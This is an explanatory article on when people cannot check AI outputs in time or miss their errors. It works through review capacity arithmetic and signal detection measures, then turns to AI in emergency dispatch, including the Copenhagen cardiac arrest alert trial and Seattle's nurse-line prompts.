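# When people cannot check AI outputs: time limits in emergency response and automated trading, and errors that human review misses

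## What does it take to check an AI output, and when is there too little time?

Checking, or verifying, an AI output means comparing it with independent evidence before relying on it. People do this, or should, whenever they act on an output such as a summary of a court ruling, an alert during an emergency call or a suggested diagnosis. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and most deployment guidelines all assume that reviewers can scrutinize what they approve, regardless of volume. But reviewers sometimes lack the time to check, and sometimes they miss errors even when they have plenty of time. Distinguishing these two problems requires a few concepts, several of which come from the study of nuclear plant operators rather than from AI.

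### The steps of a check

A nurse receives an AI-written summary of a patient's file that includes the line "no known allergies". She first has to notice, among forty other lines, that this one matters. Then she has to work out whether the software copied it from the record or inferred it from an empty field. Naito counts the effort of this step separately, because a reader of generated text, unlike someone reading a thermometer, doesn't know in advance what kind of information she is getting. Next she finds independent evidence (the allergy record, or the patient), compares it with the line, and acts, which may mean correcting the summary or withholding a drug.

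The check has to be independent, so rereading the summary more slowly does not count, and neither does asking the same system whether it is sure. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) warn in *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on AI in research, that claims circulating within a closed argument do not corroborate one another. They add that a paper attached to a claim does not support it until somebody has read the paper and found the evidence there.

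Nuclear safety analysts divide human action in much the same way. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method for estimating how often plant operators fail, separates detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, and adds coordination where several teams take part. A failure in any one of these generally causes the whole action to fail. Likewise, if the nurse gets each of her five steps right 95% of the time, and her slips are independent, she completes the whole check correctly about 77% of the time.

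*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, argues that human approval is mostly a formality unless the reviewer has good enough evidence, enough time to judge it, permission to step in, and the ability to change what happens next. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly interprets Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present.

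### Before, during or after

A person can check an AI system's output at three points. Under prior approval, a person must approve the output before it takes effect. Under live supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under after-the-fact review, outputs take effect first, and someone later examines all of them or a sample. Much of the literature calls prior approval "human in the loop" and live supervision "human on the loop", though usage is inconsistent.

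*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes required approval from a power of veto by what the person's action causes. It describes required approval as a gate and a power of veto as a switch. If a distracted operator does nothing, a gate holds every output back, while a switch lets every output through. A slow check at a gate therefore delays the output, but a slow check with a switch allows any error in the output to do damage. The two can look almost identical on a screen, where one design has a button marked "approve" and the other has a button marked "veto" and a thirty-second countdown.

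*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes an example of after-the-fact review, in which tutors read the logs of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers. Their feedback may improve later answers, but the student has already read the one being reviewed. Baum and Laux add that whether a review is late depends on whether the person can step in before the output takes effect, not on how much time has passed. For example, if a batch of decisions sits overnight until a reviewer releases it, the reviewer can still stop any one of them.

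One machine can give people different levels of control over different actions. In Baum and Laux's example, a car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. A person can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

None of these arrangements is safe by default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest control, but notes that it degrades into rubber-stamping under high volume. Live supervision depends on vigilance. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a legal commentary by Htin, describes how people get worse at detecting anomalies during passive monitoring, which psychologists call vigilance decrement.

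### Enough time for one output

A person can check an AI output only if checking it takes less time than is available. Checking time is how long a competent person needs to notice the output, understand it, compare it with evidence and respond. The time available starts when the output appears and ends when people can no longer easily undo the effects of acting on it or failing to act.

This closely follows the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which is about operators responding to fires, not AI. In that report, the time available runs from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody takes it. Any minutes that an alert spends unread on a screen therefore count as part of that time.

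The same guide distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. A crew that finishes in time on one attempt out of three has shown only that the action is feasible. Locked doors, stiff handwheels and ordinary differences between crews cause delays that a calm demonstration does not reveal, so the guide calls for extra time to cover them. Office reviewers face similar delays, such as finding that a records system has logged them out.

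An average checking time is therefore the wrong number to compare with a deadline. If checks take four minutes on average but one in five takes more than five minutes, then with a five-minute deadline, one output in five takes effect before its check is finished. The Commission's later method accounts for this by treating the time required and the time available as distributions and calculating the chance that the first exceeds the second.

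### Enough time for all of them

A reviewer usually has more than one output to check. Suppose 600 arrive during a 480-minute shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 6 minutes, the reviewer can check only 80 of them, or 13%.

Naito states the general condition as

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where $V$ is the number of outputs, $L$ the time a proper review of one takes, and $C$ the reviewer time available. In the example $V \times L$ is 3,600 minutes and $C$ is 480, and the ratio between them, which Naito calls coverage, is the same 13%. Naito presents the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions such as patent offices and courts, but for a single desk it is hard to see how it could be false.

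The reviewer can either check 80 outputs properly and let the other 520 through unread, or spend 48 seconds on each of the 600. The second option may be worse, even though it looks much better in the log, which would show 600 completed reviews.

Now suppose 5% of the 600 outputs are wrong, which makes 30 errors. A reviewer who checks 80 outputs at random and catches every error among them will find 4 on average, leaving 26 undetected. Suppose a new version of the software then errs half as often, but the volume doubles because outputs are easy to produce. There are still 30 errors, but the 80 checks now cover under 7% of the outputs and find 2 errors on average, leaving 28 undetected. More errors get through even though the software is more accurate. Checking the riskier outputs first would help, provided the reviewer has a reliable way to identify them. Hiring more reviewers helps too, though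 perhaps less than one would expect. By Naito's arithmetic, if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years.

Even when a reviewer has time to check every output in a shift, some checks can come too late because outputs bunch up. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard queueing formula to human review. If each check takes six minutes and outputs arrive at random times, a reviewer with 40 outputs in a shift is busy half the time, and an output waits 3 minutes on average before its check begins. With 72 outputs, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 27 minutes. The reviewer could in principle check all 72, but if each decision is due ten minutes after the output arrives, most of the checks will come too late. Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that a reviewer facing a long queue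 minimizes total time lost by checking fewer outputs and checking them less thoroughly. That result comes from a model, not from observation, but it means scrutiny can drop when the load is heaviest even if reviewers are not lazy.

### Counting hits and misses

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. Such detection can miss a real case or raise a false alarm, and a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show how often each error occurs. In an invented example to illustrate the usual measures, software listens to 1,000 emergency calls, 20 of which concern a stroke.

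Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system or person detects. If the software flags 16 of the 20 strokes, its sensitivity is 80%.

Specificity is the share of condition-free cases that the system or person does not flag. If the software does not flag 931 of the other 980 calls, its specificity is 95%.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Of the 65 alerts the software has raised, 16 were correct, so its positive predictive value is about 25%.

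That last number is lower than people often expect from the two before it because strokes are rare among the calls. Even a small rate of false alarms therefore produces more alerts than the real strokes do. Whoever checks these alerts will find that three out of four are false, and may start to treat the next one as probably false.

The same measures apply to the human reviewer. Here the "condition" is an error in the output, and sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches.

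Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. For example, a dispatcher might hear a caller's speech slurring but record the call as a simple fall because the screen shows no alert. This bias makes reviewers less likely to notice the errors they are there to catch.

### Which errors more time can cure

How much an extra minute helps depends on what it takes to find the error. There are roughly four cases:

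1. The error is visible on the page. A column of figures does not add up to its total, or an appointment falls on 31 June.
2. A quick look-up finds it. A cited case does not exist, or a phone number belongs to somebody else.
3. Only reading and understanding the source reveals it. The case exists and the citation is correct, but the summary has the court affirming a judgment that it in fact reversed.
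4. Only later events reveal it. Software rates a caller as low risk, and the caller collapses an hour afterwards.

Errors visible on the page take seconds to find, so extra time mostly helps readers who were rushing. It makes the most difference for errors that require looking something up. A reviewer with 48 seconds skips the database, but one with five minutes can open it and needs little expertise to see that a cited case isn't there.

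Misreported sources are harder to catch. The reader needs time, the training to follow the source, and a reason to open it, since a fluent sentence about a ruling reads equally well whether the court affirmed or reversed. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and that a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. Even a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. The boundaries between the four cases therefore depend on the reader, since a specialist may notice an error on the page that a novice would find only by checking the source, if at all.

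Reviewers cannot catch some errors before the deadline, however much they read, because the evidence will only come from later events. Htin describes a related problem, in which a hospital buys a diagnostic tool because it detects patterns in scans that people cannot see, then asks a clinician to verify the result by looking at the scan. Looking for longer won't help the clinician verify it, though a biopsy might.

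Bartolucci and Vivo put the general shape into a formula. After $r$ hours of review, the probability that a draft still contains an undetected error is

$$p(r) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa r}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of an error before any review, $\kappa$ is the reviewer's skill at checking, and $p_\infty$ is the floor, the probability of error that remains however long review goes on. Suppose one draft in five is wrong, the floor is 5%, and every ten minutes of review removes half of the errors above the floor. After ten minutes 12.5% of drafts are still wrong, after twenty just under 9%, and after an hour a little over 5%. The second half-hour lowers the error rate by less than two percentage points. Bartolucci and Vivo assumed this curve rather than measuring it, but it fits the four cases reasonably well. Errors that only later events can reveal are part of the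 floor, and so are many misreported sources when the reader lacks expertise.

A human check can fail because the decision is due before a competent person could finish checking. This can happen in emergency dispatch, where researchers have run a trial of AI alerts for cardiac arrest, and in automated trading, although most of the software used there is ordinary automation rather than AI. A check can also fail when the person takes enough time but still misses the error. For example, a lawyer with a week to spare may not notice that a case summary reverses the outcome. The failure is one of time if the same person, with the same materials but no deadline, would find the error, and one of detection if they would still approve the output.

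## How much time does an emergency call leave to check an AI alert?

When a person's heart stops outside a hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to work out what has happened from the caller's description, then talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep blood moving until an ambulance arrives. According to The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*, the chance of survival drops by about 10% for every minute without CPR. There is therefore no fixed deadline for checking an AI alert, but each extra question that delays CPR slightly lowers the patient's chance of survival.

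### How fast dispatchers are supposed to be, and how fast they are

Emergency services have time targets that can stand in for a deadline. The American Heart Association expects a high-performing service to recognise a cardiac arrest in a median of under 60 seconds, and treats 90 seconds as the minimum acceptable standard. The corresponding limits for a caller's first chest compression under a dispatcher's instructions are 90 and 150 seconds.

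*Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* (Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues, 2021) audited recordings of 936 cardiac arrests from 2018 and found that dispatchers were much slower. The median time to recognition was 113 seconds, and the middle half of the times ranged from 62 to 204 seconds. The Association's rules exclude calls in which recognition is unusually hard or unnecessary, for example because the caller is hysterical or has already started CPR. Of the 760 arrests that remained, dispatchers recognised 20% within 60 seconds, 35% within 90 seconds and 85% at some point in the call. The first chest compression under instruction came at a median of 240 seconds. Ambulances left at a median of 88 seconds, so a crew was often on its way before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

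Byrsell and colleagues estimate that recognising every arrest within 60 seconds would have saved 25 more people in their sample. They assumed that patients whose arrests took longer to recognise would then have survived as often as the others. The estimate may therefore be too high or too low, depending on who those patients are. For example, Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues found in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024), a review of 62 studies, that when patients gasp after their heart stops, the arrest is harder to recognise over the phone but they are more likely to survive.

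### The Copenhagen trial

An AI alert could save time if the software correctly recognized a cardiac arrest before the dispatcher did. A model tested by researchers in Denmark seemed to do this on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. According to a review by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, the model detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests in a median of 44 seconds, while dispatchers detected 72.5% in a median of 54 seconds. But the test did not show how dispatchers would respond to the model's alerts.

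Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran the same model on live calls to the Copenhagen emergency service. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far, and it flagged the call once that probability passed a preset threshold. In about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the others, the system only recorded the time of the alert.

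The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. They could ignore a warning or act on it, and if they acted on it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The software could not send anything by itself, so this is a case of prior approval.

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomised 5,242 flagged calls. They analysed the 654 in which Denmark's cardiac arrest registry confirmed an arrest and no other reason for exclusion applied.

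| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time from start of call to alert | 83 s | 80 s |
| Mean time from start of call to recognition | 103 s | 102 s |
| Interval between alert and recognition | 20 s | 22 s |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time from start of call to CPR instructions | 151 s | 149 s |

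Showing the alert made no clear difference to how often or how quickly dispatchers recognised an arrest. Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with the alert, but this was not statistically significant (P = .15; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time). Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see it.

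The alert also came late, at 83 seconds on average. This was past the 60-second target and left a dispatcher aiming for the 90-second minimum only seven seconds to read the warning and decide whether to believe it. The comparison is rough, because the targets concern medians and these figures are means. It also understates the time available in Copenhagen, where the clock includes about 15 seconds for the police to hand over the call. Excluding the handover leaves 22 seconds, about as long as the dispatchers actually took.

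### Why most of the alerts were false

Of the 169,049 calls that the software processed, 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest that an ambulance crew had not itself witnessed, or about one in 152. The software's sensitivity was 85.0%, so it correctly flagged about 944 of them. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. The positive predictive value follows from these numbers:

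$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.850 \times 1{,}110}{0.850 \times 1{,}110 + 0.026 \times 167{,}939} \approx \frac{944}{944 + 4{,}366} \approx 17.8\%.$$

More than four in five alerts were false, even though the software raised no alert on over 97% of calls without a cardiac arrest. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag only about 0.56% of those calls, less than a quarter of its actual rate.

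An alert still raised the probability of a cardiac arrest from under 1% to about 18%. Dispatchers missed more arrests than the software did, with a sensitivity of 77.5%, but their own judgment was more reliable for confirming one. Their specificity was 99.6%, and when they identified an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. A dispatcher who hears nothing alarming therefore has good reason to doubt an alert.

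She also had little chance to learn when to trust it. Over sixteen months, the trial showed staff 2,581 alerts, about five a day for the entire centre, and on average one of those five was real.

### Checking the alert takes the same questions as recognising the arrest

Suppose the warning appears during a call about an elderly man who has collapsed in his kitchen. The dispatcher wants to know whether this is one of the 18%. The software based its alert on what the caller has already said, so to check it independently she needs new information about the man, which only the caller can give. She asks whether he is conscious and whether he is breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, she should assume cardiac arrest, send help and start CPR instructions. Dispatch trainers call this "no, no, go", and Byrsell and colleagues cite a 92% recognition rate for it when the caller can assess both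 consciousness and breathing.

A dispatcher who has seen no alert should be asking these questions anyway. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021) reviewed 32 studies in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* and found that dispatchers are more likely to recognise an arrest when they deal with breathing adequately. They recognise it later when they first pursue whatever the caller believes is wrong. Checking the alert is therefore the same work as recognising the arrest, and we would expect it to take the same time with or without an alert. The 20 and 22 seconds fit this well.

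Blomberg and colleagues conclude instead that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and may need more training. Their timings can't show whether they are right, because a dispatcher who ignored the alert and one who checked it would both ask questions, and both might recognise the arrest about 20 seconds later. To tell them apart, someone would have to listen to the calls for whether the alert changed what the dispatcher asked next. The 22 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise despite an alert look more like non-compliance, but even in those calls the dispatcher may have asked about breathing and received a wrong answer.

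Callers often give wrong answers about breathing. Many people whose hearts have stopped go on gasping, snoring or gurgling for a while, which doctors call agonal breathing, and callers often report this as normal breathing. The Ottawa Hospital says that a quarter of patients make such sounds and that these account for up to half of all missed arrests, while the prevalence was 30% to 60% in the studies reviewed by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues. More time does not necessarily help, because the dispatcher has asked the right question and the caller has sincerely given a wrong answer.

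The software is vulnerable to the same mistake because it depends on the same caller. Among the arrests that the Copenhagen model missed, the caller had described some other condition in 31% and normal breathing in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. Such problems mislead dispatchers too. An alert is therefore a less independent second opinion than it may appear, though it does add something. In a Swedish test of a similar model, which Juul Grabmayr and colleagues also describe, the software recognised 6% of arrests that dispatchers missed, and dispatchers recognised 4% that the software missed.

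Dispatchers could save time by asking only whether the patient is conscious, but many more people would receive a cardiac arrest response they don't need. One American study of 679 unconscious patients compared this approach with the two-question protocol. Asking only about consciousness would have caught every arrest, compared with 90% for the two questions, but it would also have tripled the number of other patients who received a cardiac arrest response.

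Getting dispatchers to ask both questions consistently may help more than an alert does. A Danish service trained its staff to follow its existing protocol strictly on every call, and recognition rose from 82% to 93%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed, but the gain was much larger than in the Copenhagen trial.

### What obeying every alert would have done

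Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had acted on every alert without checking it. They missed 22 of these with the alert on screen and 32 when the system suppressed it. They would also have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner. At The Ottawa Hospital's rate of 10% a minute, a 20-second delay reduces a patient's chance of survival by roughly 3%, so most of the benefit would probably have come from recognising the 54 arrests that were missed during the call.

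But the software also gave 4,283 false alerts. In 1,519 of those calls the dispatchers had sent less than a full cardiac arrest response, so following the alerts would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens from 56,449 to 57,968. That is an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 more urgent ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. The other 2,764 patients had apparently received an urgent ambulance already, which suggests that many false alerts were for people seriously ill with something else.

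The 2.7% increase is for ambulances only, and a dispatcher who followed an alert was also supposed to send a physician-staffed vehicle. Still, the increase is small enough to make following the alerts look attractive. An 18% chance of cardiac arrest can justify sending an ambulance if missing an arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance needlessly. The dispatcher can also keep questioning the caller while the ambulance is on its way, and turn it back if the patient is awake and talking. The same approach doesn't work for CPR, because the dispatcher has to talk to the caller about the patient to get compressions started.

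All of this is a projection, because no dispatcher in Copenhagen followed every alert. Dispatchers who got used to following every alert might start asking their own questions later or less carefully.

### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial had little room to find a benefit. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests in those calls without any help, compared with 77.5% overall. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have improved the rate by only 9.5 points. They also included 654 calls, fewer than the 712 their plan required. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the alerts from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than against a modest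 one, which remains quite possible.

The researchers excluded most of the randomised calls from the analysis. Of the 4,588 excluded, 4,283 had false alerts, and the rest were removed for reasons such as repeat calls about the same patient. The rules were set in advance and applied to both groups, so the exclusions probably didn't favour either one. But the exclusions limit the main result to real arrests. The comparison doesn't include how often false alerts persuaded dispatchers or how much time dispatchers lost on them, so the trial doesn't test automation bias.

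The same dispatchers also handled both kinds of call. They may have learnt from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The software was also often offline because its servers were too small, and it processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls. Dispatchers who saw no alert could not tell whether the software had found nothing, had suppressed its alert or was offline, so they had no reason to treat the missing alert as evidence against an arrest. They might treat it that way in a service where the software ran all the time.

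The paper also has some small inconsistencies. The recognition rate with alerts is 93.1% in the text and 93.7% in the table, though both list 296 recognised arrests. The higher rate would fit a total of 316 calls rather than 318. One sentence assigns the counts of recognised arrests to the wrong groups, and the mean recognition time with alerts is 1.72 minutes in the text and 1.71 in the table. None of this changes the conclusion. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, rated the trial as raising "some concerns" about bias, the middle of three grades and better than most studies in their review received.

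### Newer systems

The Copenhagen model predates enormous improvements in speech recognition and language models. Researchers had already tested it on calls from 2014, and the trial ended in 2019. Nobody seems to have shown that a current system helps dispatchers recognise more arrests, though one might raise fewer false alarms. Lee and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found 18 on AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and one on which patients should get an ambulance first when there were too few. Of the 11 studies that developed new models, none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. Two studies used large language models, but neither used them to recognise cardiac arrest in real calls. The review left out preprints and conference papers, so it may have missed very recent work.

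Better software would still depend on how quickly the caller provides information. The Swedish model recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for the dispatchers on the same calls, and it recognised only 36% within 60 seconds. Some of that delay may come from the software, but some is surely the time a caller needs to give an address, go over to the patient and describe what they see.

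The next substantial evidence on recognising cardiac arrest may come from Canada, where a team led from The Ottawa Hospital has received $1.6 million to test an AI tool in several 911 centres. The tool searches the caller's words for phrases such as "making strange sounds", then shows the dispatcher how likely cardiac arrest is and why. This might make checking faster than it was in Copenhagen. The dispatcher would still have to question the caller, but could ask directly about the sounds that triggered the alert.

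The centres will alternate between periods with and without the tool, so dispatchers will know when they have help, and habits they pick up in one period may carry over into the next. But the researchers will measure bystander CPR and survival as well as recognition, and will examine whether dispatchers trust and use the tool. Christian Vaillancourt, who leads the study, says early testing suggests the approach could improve survival by about five per cent and save 2,000 lives a year. Canada has a cardiac arrest every 12 minutes, or about 44,000 a year, so he appears to mean five more survivors for every hundred arrests. In Byrsell and colleagues' Swedish sample, only 7% of patients were alive after 30 days. A five-point gain would be extraordinary, and there are no results yet to support it.

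Other researchers have studied what happens after the dispatcher recognises the arrest. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, an AI agent that gives CPR instructions, and a 2026 study of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The researchers compared ChatCPR's instructions with those dispatchers gave in recordings of 12 real 911 calls. ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps and the dispatchers 85%. For more advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions, ChatCPR covered 99% and the dispatchers 63%.

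These are large differences, but they come from 12 calls in which a dispatcher had already begun CPR instructions, so they don't show whether AI can recognise an arrest or whether anyone can check its alert in time. No caller in those recordings followed ChatCPR's instructions, and the researchers say it still needs careful real-world testing.

Experts can check the software's instructions before a call, which they can't do with its alerts. The correct way to compress an adult's chest is the same on every call, so experts can compare the instructions with the guidelines in advance, whereas people can find out only during the call whether a particular patient is in cardiac arrest. Checking in advance matters because instructions can leave out steps, and a bystander busy helping a patient is unlikely to notice. In simulated emergencies, the general-purpose chatbots that the researchers tested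 covered on average 90% of the basic steps and 70% of the advanced ones.

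## What happens when AI sorts emergency calls or warnings go out unchecked?

Emergency services now use AI for much more than detecting cardiac arrest. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought it should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The 42% includes centres that were only evaluating a product, so the share using AI on calls may be much lower. Adoption also varies by place. In Utah, 24 of the 28 emergency call centres already use AI to answer non-emergency lines, according to FOX 13 Utah's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*.

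These uses vary widely in how much human checking they keep, from a paramedic correcting an AI transcript twice before anyone relies on it to software answering a caller who never reaches a person.

### Transcripts that paramedics correct

Seattle scheduled a pilot of AI transcription to start in August 2026 and run for at least six months. Paramedics and emergency medical technicians use an app from the Danish company Corti to transcribe their conversations with patients. According to Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), responders still take handwritten notes, which count as the source of truth, and correct the transcript against them. A language model then fills in a template with details such as blood pressure and medicines, with links back to the transcript. Responders also check the template before pasting it into the patient's record by hand.

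This is prior approval with independent evidence, since the notes don't come from the software. But the department wants the app partly because the notes are incomplete. A responder can't write down a blood pressure while taking it, so the times in the notes are estimates, and the app should record them more accurately. If the app gets a time wrong, checking it against the notes may not reveal the error. The pilot doesn't keep a recording, so nobody can play the conversation back. The only other check is the responder's memory, which is probably good just after the call and worse after three more patients.

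Responders have at least some choice about when to check, but once they complete a record, the records system locks it and later corrections appear only as additions. Motivation may be a harder problem, because the app is supposed to save time yet adds two checks to the notes responders already take. If those checks take longer than the typing they replace, responders will be tempted to skim.

### Help during a live call

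Dispatchers have less time than paramedics writing up a case. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, 911 dispatchers use an AI assistant called Cora, which doesn't speak to callers. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* says Cora ticks off the information the dispatcher has collected. It can also log notes and addresses and suggest questions suited to the emergency, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*.

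In this arrangement, the Cora software partly checks the dispatcher. If Cora fails to tick an item the caller has already covered, the dispatcher only asks one unnecessary question. But if it ticks an item the caller never covered, the dispatcher may skip a question that matters, and nothing on the screen would prompt the dispatcher to return to it.

### AI agents on non-emergency lines

Many centres have gone further on their non-emergency lines and now let software talk to callers directly. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office receives 1,200 to 1,800 non-emergency calls a day, which its 911 operators also answer. Since March 2026 an AI agent called Hyper has handled up to 20% of these calls, or at most about 360 a day. It gives out information, texts links, and transfers callers to the right agency, but it does not answer 911 calls.

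Nobody approves Hyper's answers one by one, so the office did most of its checking before the launch. Captain Nathan Rowley, who commands the communications centre, told Police1, a news site for police, that staff spent six months testing the agent and trying to confuse it. The agent had access to tens of thousands of recorded calls. Once it rarely needed correcting, staff let it answer real calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, while they watched and could step in. Rowley says waits on the non-emergency line have since halved, though the office is still collecting data.

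Hyper also transfers a caller to a person when it can't tell how to help or detects an emergency. This only catches mistakes when the software detects some sign that it can't handle the call. Lezle, a similar agent in Craighead County, Arkansas, made mistakes without detecting such a sign. In its first days, it told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash, according to Terra Summers, a dispatcher cited in Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*. Summers also says that words such as "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" send a caller straight to a person. Someone calmly reporting a dented car might use none of them.

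Only the caller could have caught that error during the call, and most callers don't know the county's policy on crashes. Dispatchers eventually found out and reported it to their administrators. It is unclear how many callers had followed the advice by then.

Snohomish County keeps a person involved for longer. Its AI agent, Ava, has taken more than 220,000 non-emergency calls since 2024 and immediately transfers emergencies to a dispatcher. When a FOX 13 Seattle reporter made a test call about a car parked in a fire lane, Ava took the details in about three minutes and said a dispatcher would review the call. The dispatcher can correct a wrong address, or a complaint Ava rated as less urgent than it is, before deciding whether to send anyone. The review uses up some of the time Ava saves, but a car in a fire lane can usually wait.

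The main argument for AI call-handling systems is that reducing dispatchers' work should help them answer 911 calls faster. Evidence for this is still limited. AI handles over 40% of non-emergency calls in Norfolk, Virginia, but the city's 911 manager gave no data showing faster emergency responses when he spoke to WTKR for *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*.

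New Orleans uses software to screen duplicate reports of a crash when its call-takers are busy. A crash on a main road can prompt dozens of calls, most of which add nothing new. But one of those callers may have seen a second crash, or a fire in the first. The software runs when nobody is free to check it, so its safety depends on how easily a caller with new information can still reach a call-taker.

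### Seattle's prompts to send callers to a nurse

In Seattle, AI prompts dispatchers during live 911 calls to send less help. In 2022, the city's Fire Department began transferring some callers with minor problems to a nurse line. Its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs the line from Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

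Since December 2023, Corti's software has monitored every 911 medical call in Seattle. When it detects a call that seems suitable for the nurse line, it shows the dispatcher a message. For more than two years, the department neither told callers about the system nor put it through public review. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) made the system public in June 2026.

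Seattle dispatchers can follow the prompt or ignore it, as dispatchers could with the alerts in the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial. But following a mistaken prompt in Seattle leaves someone who needs an ambulance waiting for a nurse, whereas following a mistaken alert in Copenhagen sent an ambulance that nobody needed.

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department has since corrected this to 32%. Neither figure shows whether dispatchers transferred the right callers. Suppose transfers rose from 1,000 to 1,320. If all 320 extra callers had minor complaints, the prompts freed ambulances for sicker people. The increase would still be 32% if ten of those callers were having heart attacks.

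Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, since some used the nurse line much more than others. He told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. This is weak evidence that dispatchers weren't accepting every prompt, because if they had been, they would probably have used the nurse line at similar rates. It also means that how a call is handled may still depend on which dispatcher answers.

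Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, confirmed to Beekman that the department has no figures to share on whether the prompts improve or worsen outcomes for callers.

### Why a wrong transfer stays invisible

Two callers might report the same vague stomach pain. The dispatcher sends an ambulance to the first, and the crew finds only indigestion, so the department has a record that the trip was unnecessary. The dispatcher transfers the second caller instead of sending an ambulance, but she is having a heart attack. No crew examines her, so the department has no record that the decision was wrong.

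A nurse may still order her an ambulance. But when the department set up the nurse line in 2022, it changed AMR's contract to exempt nurse-ordered ambulances from the city's time standards and tracking. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, said these calls are lower-level emergencies, so "they are now out of our system" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Callers can wait hours for these ambulances, and the city doesn't know how many do.

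The department can therefore routinely learn which ambulances it sent needlessly, but it learns mostly by chance which ones it wrongly held back, when a patient calls again, a hospital complains or a family sues. Judging the prompts by the department's own records would probably make them seem safer than they are.

To find wrong transfers, the city would have to link each transferred call to the nurse's decision, the arrival time of any ambulance, and what a hospital eventually diagnosed. Listening to the recording would not be enough, because the second caller may have answered every question honestly and sounded like someone with a minor complaint. A recording can show that a dispatcher skipped a question, and the department has long used Corti's AI to check completed calls for this, because its staff can review only a small percentage.

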